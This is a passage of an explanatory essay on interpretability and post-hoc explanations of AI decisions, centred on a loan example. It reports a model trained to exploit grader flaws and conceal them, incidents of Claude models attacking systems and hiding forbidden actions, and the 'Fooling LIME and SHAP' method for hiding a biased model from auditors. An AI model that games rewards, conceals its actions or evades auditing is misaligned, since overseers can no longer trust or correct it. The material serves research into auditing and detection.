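*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay by Cammarata published by Goodfire in 2026, gives a more hopeful estimate. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that the cat-and-car neuron belongs to a network with ordinary design faults. After improvements to the design, with no change to the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If this holds for large language models, researchers could study their neurons directly instead of relying on an autoencoder's approximation. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026),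 a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives a far lower figure for how much researchers understand.

The published figures are so far apart because they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts on which an attribution graph gave satisfying insight | About 25% |
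| Ameisen and colleagues | Test prompts on which features could stand in for the neurons of a small 18-layer model and still give the same next word | 50% |
| Cammarata | Neuron responses in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that have one main job | About 90% |
| Hilton, in *Media Monitor* | Inner workings of the leading models that researchers understand | Under 0.01% |

Cammarata and Hilton could both be roughly right. Someone could know what every employee at a bank does and still not know how the bank came to refuse a particular loan.

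Researchers validate their findings mainly by intervening in the model, and the results are encouraging over short distances within it. In the small model, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off. But when they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the two models diverged over successive layers. Interventions may also have to be unnaturally strong. To make Haiku give a synonym where the prompt asked for an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to amplify the relevant features to as much as six times their normal strength. They take such cases as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

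### Comparison with simpler methods

Knowing how a model works is useful in practice only if it lets people do something that easier methods would not let them do as well. Barez and colleagues write that many researchers assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several comparisons. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they lag well behind feature lists built with labelled examples when the aim is to control or edit a model, because too many things have to change at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with classical sparse coding, which searches afresh for the best description of each set of activations instead of applying a fixed formula. The autoencoders failed when familiar concepts appeared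 in new combinations, mainly because of the lists of features they had learned. Simple probes also had difficulty with these combinations. This matters for lending because a refusal most needs a second look when the applicant has an unusual mix of circumstances.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that a model's activations do not determine a single correct list of features. Two auditors could break the same model down into different features, and both lists could fit the data, much as two versions of an additive model can divide the points differently between income and debt.

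Two of the best-known interpretability teams have changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring whether its methods help. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim at a full understanding of neural networks and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than failure. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more.

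The best recent result comes from a method that doesn't use lists of features. Anthropic concedes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the outputs of its earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes a set of activations in ordinary words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information. In an auditing test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

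But a description that allows good rebuilding can still contain false sentences. Barez and colleagues also suggest that some of what a network computes may be impossible to describe faithfully in human language.

### Evidence for developers, evaluators and regulators

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that would not have revealed its motive if asked. Researchers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the programs that grade models during training, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with an extra verse about the poem. They had also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws. A feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 short test conversations, but in only one case when the same prompts were given without the conversation format. Turning down this feature and related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

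An evaluator could bring evidence like this to a developer who denied that the model had such a goal. It is stronger evidence than the developer's assurance or what the model outputs about its goals, and another evaluator with access could repeat the experiment. However, the researchers knew the hidden goal before they looked, and a real auditor would not. The goal was also only part of the explanation when the same model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, since most of the influence came from other paths.

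Developers already use these methods to investigate incidents. Lindsey lists forensic work on cases where Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and says the team also needs to explain the causes to the public. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

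Outsiders can do some of this work. *circuit-tracer*, a public software package, computes attribution graphs and lets users change features in any model for which someone has trained transcoders. But every method described here requires access to activations, and Barez and colleagues note that people who use a model as a black box often don't have it. A regulator checking a developer's findings about a closed model would need the developer to grant access, or a law that compelled it to.

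### An individual decision

Some of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples come close to explaining a decision about one person. In one, they described to Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances". The graph showed active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers turned the features down, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

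A patient could understand the explanation "mainly because you are pregnant and your blood pressure is high", and the intervention gives some reason to believe it. But Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case and warn against relying on the model without a doctor. In another example, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model produced a question about chest pain. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing two diagnoses.

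A bank that explained refusals this way would face further problems. Most methods for tracing circuits explain one word of output at a time, so the bank would have to make its model answer with a single "approve" or "refuse". Specialists would have to label and group the features for each applicant. If the method worked as often as it did on Lindsey and colleagues' prompts, about three in four applicants would receive no satisfactory explanation. The rest would receive partial explanations, which could show that the missed payment counted but could not rule out that the postcode did too.

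The bank's auditors might still find such a graph useful, for example to investigate a pattern of suspicious refusals. For the letter to the applicant, it would be easier and more direct to rerun the application without the missed payment, as the clerk did in the first loan example.

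## The case for explaining a decision without opening the model

The clerk who reran the application without the missed payment could explain the refusal without knowing the bank's formula. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that affected people can generally get what they need this way. It proposes three aims for an explanation, based on what a person might want to do with it: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change to get a better one. None of these requires explaining the model's internal logic.

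Their example of an explanation is that a bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, but would have granted it at £45,000. This describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, which a person can understand even if the model has millions of parameters. Sokol and Flach would call this functional understanding, which is enough to use something without knowing how it works.

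The argument is probably strongest when someone wants to contest a decision. A company may hold tens of thousands of pieces of data about a person, and the right to correct errors is not much use to someone who doesn't know which pieces mattered. An applicant who is told that a missed payment was decisive knows which bank statement to look for.

A few statements of this kind also reveal little about a company's secret formula, and Wachter and colleagues think such statements are less likely than full disclosure to expose other people's data. They want companies to provide them on request for every such decision, favourable or not. But they accept that explanations of single decisions cannot supply the statistics needed to detect bias, and that people who need to know how a system works will need more information.

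### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. To find one, a program looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the score for the altered data, and y′ is the score the applicant wanted. The first term penalises missing that score, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target. If the model is a neural network, the software that trained it can do the search by adjusting the inputs instead of the weights.

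The applicant in the loan example scored 36 and needed 40. Any one of three changes would have been enough:

- An income of 42 instead of 38: 20 + 42 − 12 − 10 = 40
- A debt of 4 instead of 6: 20 + 38 − 8 − 10 = 40
- No missed payment: 20 + 38 − 12 − 0 = 46

So would a combination, such as an income of 40 with a debt of 5.

Which change is smallest depends on the distance measure d. If the program simply adds up the differences, the distances are 4 for income, 2 for debt and 1 for the missed payment, so the missed payment comes out nearest. But this treats a missed payment as equal to a thousand euros, and if the bank recorded income in single euros, the distance for income would be 4,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each difference by how much that input usually varies:

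d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from their median. If it is 10 for income, 2 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments, the distances are 0.4, 1 and 2, so income is the nearest change and the missed payment the farthest. A bank that reports only the nearest counterfactual would give this applicant a different reason under each measure.

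Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They then looked for the smallest changes that would give each of five students an average prediction, and the results depended on how they measured distance. With plain squared distances, the program proposed earlier grade averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, which nobody could have. With the scaled measure, it left all five students' earlier grades alone and changed their exam scores. It also changed the race of the two black students to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged. A counterfactual can therefore show that a model uses a protected characteristic but can't show that it doesn't.

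### LIME

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which finds these numbers by fitting a simple model around the case in question:

1. Describe the case using features a person can recognise, such as which words a document contains.
2. Create many variations of it by removing some of the features at random.
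3. Run each variation z through the model and record the output f(z).
4. Give each variation a weight that falls with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
5. Choose a small number of features and fit a linear model g that minimises Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ lists which features the variation kept.

The weights of the simple model g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that in one case the program had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Nobody could have told from the accuracy figure alone that the program would fail on other texts.

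A local linear fit to the bank's formula would recover its weights: 1 for income, −2 for debt and −10 for missed payments. The width of the neighbourhood, σ, would not matter because the formula is linear, but most models are not. If income counted only up to 40 thousand euros, a narrow fit around this applicant's income of 38 thousand would still give one point per thousand euros. The applicant might therefore work towards an income of 42 thousand, but would then have a total score of only 38 because the last two thousand euros would not count.

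Wachter and colleagues raise this objection with a curve with a single input. The narrowest straight-line fit predicted a score of −10 at a point where the true score was 91.5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no accurate linear explanation if the model curves sharply near the case, but say the program can measure how well the line fits the variations and report this to the user.

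### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this person's score and the average. Input i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. To find v(S), the program fixes the inputs in S at the applicant's values, lets the rest vary as they do in the population, and takes the average score. The second bracket is the change in that average when input i joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The program thus adds the applicant's details one at a time, records how much each one moves the score,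 and averages over every order.

In the loan example, the average score is 45. Replacing the average income of 40 with the applicant's 38 lowers the score to 43. Replacing the average debt of 5 with the applicant's 6 lowers it to 41, and replacing the average of 0.5 missed payments with the applicant's 1 lowers it to 36. The SHAP values are therefore −2, −2 and −5, a total of −9. The order of the replacements doesn't matter here because the formula only adds its terms, so each SHAP value is the difference between the applicant's figure and the average, multiplied by the weight.

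The order in which the program adds inputs matters when they interact. Suppose the bank took another 6 points off anyone with both a debt above 5 and a missed payment, and compared the applicant with a customer who had neither. The program would attribute all 6 extra points to whichever of the two it added second. SHAP averages the results from both orders, so it attributes 3 points to each.

Lundberg and Lee proved that no other attribution of this additive type has all three properties they consider desirable: the values add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also showed that LIME's procedure yields the same values if it weights the variations in a particular way. Since the number of sets doubles with each extra input, programs often estimate the values from a sample of sets. Many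 also assume that the inputs vary independently, so they average over unlikely people, such as teenagers with thirty years of work experience.

An applicant could easily misread the three numbers. The missed payment has a value of −5, but removing it would add 10 points, because the value is measured against the average customer, who has missed half a payment. Raising income to the average would add 2 points and bring the score only to 38, which is still a refusal. The SHAP values also don't show that the applicant was only four points short.

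The SHAP values also depend on the baseline. If approved customers have an average income of 48, a debt of 4 and 0.3 missed payments, their average score is 57. Comparing the applicant with them changes the SHAP values to −10 for income, −4 for debt and −7 for missed payments, so income replaces the missed payment as the main reason. Both sets of values are correct, so a bank that reports either should also report the comparison group.

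### Similar and influential records

A bank can also explain a decision by pointing to a similar past case. A program can find one by using the distance measure d from the counterfactual search to pick the closest past borrower. With the MAD values above, a borrower with an income of 39, a debt of 6 and one missed payment is 0.1 away from the applicant. If that borrower defaulted, the bank could cite the case. Other methods show a prototype, which is a typical example of a group. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) includes a case study in which GPT-4 puts prototypes and counterfactuals into everyday language.

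Similar records need not have affected the model much. The influence of record i on the applicant's score is

f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)

where f₋ᵢ is the model trained without that record. If leaving out one past borrower changed the weight on missed payments from −10 to −9.9, the applicant would score 36.1 instead of 36, so the record's influence is −0.1. Retraining a large model once for every record would take too long, so programs usually estimate the effect from the model's derivatives.

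Influential records can help a developer find errors in the training data. They are less useful to the applicant, who cannot check or change another borrower's history. Explaining a decision this way would also require the bank to show the applicant part of someone else's file.

| Explanation | What the applicant learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | An income of 42, a debt of 4 or no missed payment would have led to approval | How the model treats other values, and whether the applicant can make the change |
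| LIME | Near this application, each thousand euros of income adds 1 point and each thousand of debt takes off 2; a missed payment takes off 10 | The pass mark, and how far from this application the weights hold |
| SHAP | Compared with the average, income cost 2 points, debt 2 and the missed payment 5 | The pass mark, and what to change |
| Similar record | A borrower with nearly the same figures defaulted | Which of those figures mattered |
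| Influential record | One past borrower's record lowered the score by 0.1 | Which of the applicant's own details mattered |

### The reasons people ask for

People do not usually want a complete list of causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and draws out findings that AI researchers had largely overlooked. Miller found that explanations are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. They are also selected, so people expect one or two causes out of a possibly endless number. Miller also found that people prefer causes to probabilities, and that explaining is a social act that depends on what the listener already believes.

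Counterfactuals suit a refused applicant because they address the contrast the applicant probably has in mind, between refusal and approval. SHAP explains why the score was 36 instead of 45, which few applicants would think to ask. Researchers sometimes distinguish contrastive explanations, which compare two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which give the smallest change to the input that would alter the outcome. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes, as with a loan. Contrastive questions are also easier to answer, according to *Explainable AI* (2017), another paper by Miller and others, because a person needs to know only the difference between two cases, not every cause, to answer completely.

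However, in lending, the bank selects the reasons. If it reports only the income counterfactual, the applicant knows what income to aim for but has no reason to check the payment record for a mistake. If it reports only the missed payment, the applicant can check the record but, if the record is correct, doesn't learn how to qualify. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, chosen with the person's abilities and circumstances in mind. Three short sentences would be enough for this applicant, but with a model that has 200 inputs, the bank would have to leave out most of the possibilities, and could leave out the ones that are easiest to contest.

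### When the suggested change doesn't work

Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision from the same model. The simplest objection to using counterfactuals for recourse is that the changes they describe may be impossible. Nobody can undo a payment they really missed, and an unrestricted search for counterfactuals may produce one that requires becoming younger. Developers can deal with this by holding some inputs constant and letting others, such as age, change in only one direction.

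A harder problem is that one change often causes another. Suppose the applicant takes a better-paid job and borrows 2,000 euros for a car to get there. Income rises to 42 as the bank suggested, but debt rises to 8, so the score is still 20 + 42 − 16 − 10 = 36. The second change can also raise the score. If the applicant puts half of any pay rise towards the debt, a rise of only 2,000 euros brings income to 40, debt to 5 and the score to 40.

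Researchers on causal recourse therefore search for actions instead of altered inputs. In the loan example, the program would look for the action a that minimises

cost(a), subject to f(x after a) ≥ 40

where "x after a" includes all the consequences of the action. Working these out takes a causal model, a set of equations for how income affects debt and so on. Wachter and colleagues do without one. They concede that linked inputs can make counterfactuals poor advice, but consider an accurate causal model extremely difficult to build and to explain to the public. They also note that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, where the inputs are more nearly independent. If a clerk mistypes someone's income, their debt stays the same. This is a good defence of counterfactuals for contesting a decision, but it does not help an applicant who is deciding whether to change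 jobs.

A change that improves the score may also leave the borrower no more able to repay. Wachter and colleagues define counterfactuals by what the decision-maker believes, whether or not the belief is true. They mention someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. In that case, "If you were a Capricorn, I would trust you" could be an accurate counterfactual even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. A causal model that includes repayment can restrict the advice to actions that make repayment more likely, but it needs even more assumptions about how borrowers' lives work.

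Advice also has to stay valid long enough for the applicant to follow it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who assumes that a counterfactual will still hold when she is two years older. It would under the bank's formula, which does not use age, but it might not under a complex model, which might even reject her for earning more than the suggested amount. A counterfactual guarantees the result only for one exact set of values. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that it provides no information about other values unless something limits how abruptly the model's output can change. The bank may also replace its model in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the bank could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within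 a set period, which would protect the applicant from all of these problems except the impossible changes.

### Letters written by language models

Few applicants know how to interpret a SHAP value of −5. Developers used to turn such numbers into fixed sentences, and *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a credit amount that "has a positive influence on the prediction". Newer tools use a large language model to write the explanation. One of them, *ContextualSHAP* (2025), adds text from OpenAI's GPT to SHAP charts, and early tests with users in healthcare suggest the text makes the charts easier to use.

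*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by David Martens and others in which members of the public found such narratives more convincing than the original SHAP output in 93% of cases. Participants' understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly.

But a language model can misinterpret numbers that it reports correctly. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write letters to 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, which covered loans, jobs, schools and law school admissions. For each letter, the model received the person's details and the three largest SHAP values. In one letter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained that the applicant had asked for 48 months to repay, while approved applicants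 averaged about 18.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated whether a feature had helped or hurt the person 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for GPT-4.1 and 71.2% for the much cheaper GPT-4o mini. Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. Usually, the letter presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the decision. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour in the jobs data, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 letters. More women than men had this much experience, so the error mainly affected women. GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important feature had helped or hurt for 70% of men but only 37% of women.

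The two most accurate models showed no such differences in accuracy between groups, but using better models did not remove every difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had access to law school applicants' race, 38% of its letters to non-white applicants and 12% of those to white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The statements were true, but they took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features, compared with 28.0% when the researchers withheld protected characteristics such as race. Withholding them also removed most of the differences in tone, but the weaker models' accuracy still differed between groups.

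*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines one explanation of a credit model's prediction. The borrower wanted a loan equal to a year's income, and the model predicted a 94% risk of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the explanation omitted it and attributed the risk to the borrower's age, income and plan to start a business, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. This is a single case, but a borrower who believed the explanation would have tried to change the wrong things, when asking for a smaller loan might have helped.

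A more convincing explanation may also make people accept wrong decisions. Marusich and colleagues gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions and asked them to judge 20 cases each, such as whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o's explanations did not make people more accurate, but neutrally worded ones made them follow its predictions more often. Much of the increase seems to have come from cases where the prediction was wrong. The participants were in the position of a loan officer, not an applicant, and GPT-4o explained its own predictions instead of SHAP values.

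Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested narratives based on SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use. When asked to judge how far off a forecast was, readers were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% of the time when they also had a narrative. A control test suggested that adding text raised readers' confidence regardless of what it said. The readers were language models standing in for people, so this is weaker evidence about applicants.

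Neither experiment shows whether a well-written letter discourages refused applicants from contesting a mistake, but a bank can at least check the letter before sending it. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to extract each claim from a letter, then compared the claims with the original SHAP values. The extraction was completely correct for 94 of 100 sampled letters. A bank can write counterfactual explanations without a language model. Wachter and colleagues used a program to insert the changed values into a fixed sentence, and a bank can rerun its model with those values to confirm that the applicant would have got the loan.

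## Whether explanations made afterwards are true to the model

An applicant who learns that an income of 42,000 euros would have led to approval will probably conclude that 43,000 would have too. Advocates of readable models and advocates of post-hoc explanation disagree most clearly about whether such conclusions are safe.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually did. A letter containing only "your score was 36" is perfectly faithful but gives the applicant nothing beyond the result. In a 2025 framework, revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues also ask that an explanation be informative, meaning that it narrows how the model could behave for other people, or for the same person in other circumstances.

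### What an explanation rules out

Suppose the applicant knows only that the bank uses a decision tree. Very many trees are possible. The score of 36 rules out every tree that would have given this applicant a different score, and leaves a collection that Günther and colleagues call F_predict. The explanation then rules out the trees for which it would be false, and leaves F_explain. To compare the two collections, pick some other people at random and list the scores that each tree would give them. The explanation is informative if

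Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

Here S is the random sample of people, "|S" means that only their scores count, and ⊊ means that the collection on the left is strictly smaller. So there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a set of scores that was possible before it. This condition is easy to meet, because an explanation passes even if it restricts only the scores of people almost identical to the applicant.

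Some common explanations fail even so. Suppose the bank reports a gradient, which is the slope of the score at the applicant's own figures, and tells the applicant that each extra thousand euros of income adds one point. Let t be the number of thousands above the present income of 38, with debt and missed payments unchanged. Two models fit the letter equally well:

- Model A: score = 36 + t
- Model B: score = 36 + t − t²

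Both models give 36 today, with a slope of 1 at that point. At an income of 42, model A gives 40 and approves the loan, while model B gives 24. Model B never gives more than 36.25, so no pay rise would be enough to get the loan approved.

The general proof works the same way. Anyone can take a differentiable function, which is one with a slope everywhere, and bend it in a tiny region around the applicant until it has whatever slope the letter reports. The scores of everyone else in the sample stay as they were. Limiting how steep the function can be does not help, because the slope could still swing from one value to another almost at once. Limiting how fast the slope changes does help. If it changes by at most β for each thousand euros, the score must lie between

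36 + t − βt²/2 and 36 + t + βt²/2

With β = 0.1, an income of 44 guarantees a score of at least 40.2, so the bank could safely promise the loan. Model B is excluded because its slope changes by 2 for each thousand euros, which is more than the limit allows.

A counterfactual is uninformative when it covers only one exact set of values, because a model that approves an income of 42 and refuses 43 is still consistent with the letter. If the bank can guarantee that no smaller change would have worked, the counterfactual is informative for any model, because the model must refuse everything closer to the applicant's present figures. Banks would use programs that search by trial and error, and these usually cannot give this guarantee. Even with the guarantee, the applicant learns only which other values would be refused, and still can't be sure that an income of 43 would be approved.

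SHAP values can also be evaded, even though they draw on the model's behaviour across the population. They depend only on the average score and on the scores of people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate those people in tiny branches and give everyone else in the sample any scores at all without changing the SHAP values. The same holds for an additive model whose curves are deep trees, even though SHAP reports exactly what each curve contributes to the applicant's score. A tree with at most K questions in a row can give at most 2ᴷ different scores, which limits how far it can do this. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, so that two random people almost never share an exact value. A count of missed payments does not fit that assumption, because thousands of customers share the same count.

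An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant and gives the same decision for most of the people it covers. Under the bank's formula, for example, the bank refuses anyone with an income below 42, a debt of at least 6 and at least one missed payment. This rule has no exceptions, so it is informative however complex the model is. If 5% of the people it covers were exceptions, a deep enough decision tree could place them anywhere within the group, and nobody could use the rule to predict a particular case.

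| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope can change only gradually |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit; or the score can change only gradually and the bank reports the counterfactual's score; or no smaller change would work |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit |
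| Anchor | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit, or the rule has no exceptions |

Günther and colleagues prove that when one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of explanations is also uninformative, provided that any anchors among them do not overlap.

These theorems are about certainty, and they cover only tabular data. They leave open whether a hundred letters could make one kind of model much more likely than another, which is how people normally learn from examples. A limit also has to be tight to be of much use. The proof for trees uses a sample of about 2ᴷ people, which is 8 for trees of depth 3 but more than a trillion for depth 40. Every real tree has a maximum depth, but the applicant has to know that it is small.

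### Models that hide what they use

Researchers had found many of these weaknesses by experiment before anyone proved a general theorem. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a lender that wants to use a biased model and has to let a regulator query it. LIME and SHAP both work by asking the model about invented people. On tabular data, LIME adds random noise to each of the applicant's values, which could produce someone with 0.4 missed payments. SHAP mixes the applicant's values with those of others. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the invented people and built a combined model:

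e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real person, and ψ(x) if not

The model f based its decisions only on race or gender, while ψ used a harmless feature. Real people therefore got biased decisions, but the explanation methods mostly measured ψ. The table shows the share of test cases in which the attack made the harmless feature rank first instead of race or gender.

| Data | What f used | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
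|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Broward County | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards. SHAP was harder to fool. When ψ used two harmless features instead of one, the attack succeeded in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The models built to fool SHAP were also less useful to the attacker, because they reproduced the biased decisions in only 75% to 91% of test cases, while those built to fool LIME reproduced them in every case.

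The attack needs a detector that can tell real people from invented ones. A regulator who could inspect the whole system, instead of only querying it, would have a good chance of finding that detector. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to foil the attack without such access. Günther and colleagues cite later studies in which researchers also manipulated counterfactuals, and another that found local explanations hard to check after the fact.

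SHAP can mislead in the same way when nobody intends it. Günther and colleagues consider two inputs that always have the same value in real data. SHAP still uses the model's scores for people for whom the two differ. No such people exist, so those scores are more or less accidental, but they affect the explanation. In this setting SHAP is uninformative even for quite simple models.

### Methods that disagree

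Data scientists often get different explanations of the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Almost all the time, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had received two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against refusal.

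Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Their measures included the share of top features that two methods had in common, and how many of those had the same rank. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top features. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both divided the picture into the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods that work on single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

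Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or greater than that for logistic regression, which fits the theory that explanations get less reliable as models get more complex. But disagreement alone doesn't prove that an explanation is false. For the bank's formula, LIME gives income a weight of +1, because more income raises the score. SHAP gives it −10 when the comparison is with approved customers, because this applicant earns 10,000 euros less than they do. The signs are opposite, and LIME ranks income last while SHAP ranks it first. Both are still exactly right about the formula, because LIME measures how the score changes as income changes, while SHAP measures how much this applicant's income raises or lowers the score compared with approved customers.

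In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. A bank that ran several explanation methods could therefore send an applicant whichever explanation it found most convenient, and its own staff might not be able to say what was wrong with that.

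One response is to train models so that explanation methods disagree less about them, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control how much. This may spare staff some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement is no substitute for checking the explanations against the model.

A single method can also give different explanations when the bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Lenders' data commonly include both income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely related. If the bank trains the same kind of model twice on the same data, with different random starting points, income may rank as the main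 factor the first time and the debt ratio the second. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found this kind of instability in 68% of them.

SHAP correctly describes each model. The explanations differ because the models do, even though they are about equally accurate. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models, which cuts reversals to below 1% and reports a tie where two inputs matter equally. The average is stable, but it doesn't describe the one model that refused the applicant. The bank could avoid this by basing its decisions on the average of the same models' scores.

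### SHAP compared with guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tested whether SHAP can answer the kind of question a refused applicant asks, such as whether a higher income would raise the score. They treat this as a test with two possible answers. Its sensitivity is how reliably it detects one answer when that answer is correct, and its specificity is how reliably it detects the other. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, any test based only on SHAP values has

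sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

in the worst case, which is no better than the coin. The same is true of Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case in question.

In a model whose only input is income, the SHAP value is the person's score minus the average score. If the applicant scores 36 and the average is 45, the value is −9, whether increasing the applicant's income from 38 would raise or lower the score. SHAP values have to add up to the gap from the average, so they depend on people whose inputs are very different from the applicant's, but the applicant wants to know how small changes to their own inputs would affect the score.

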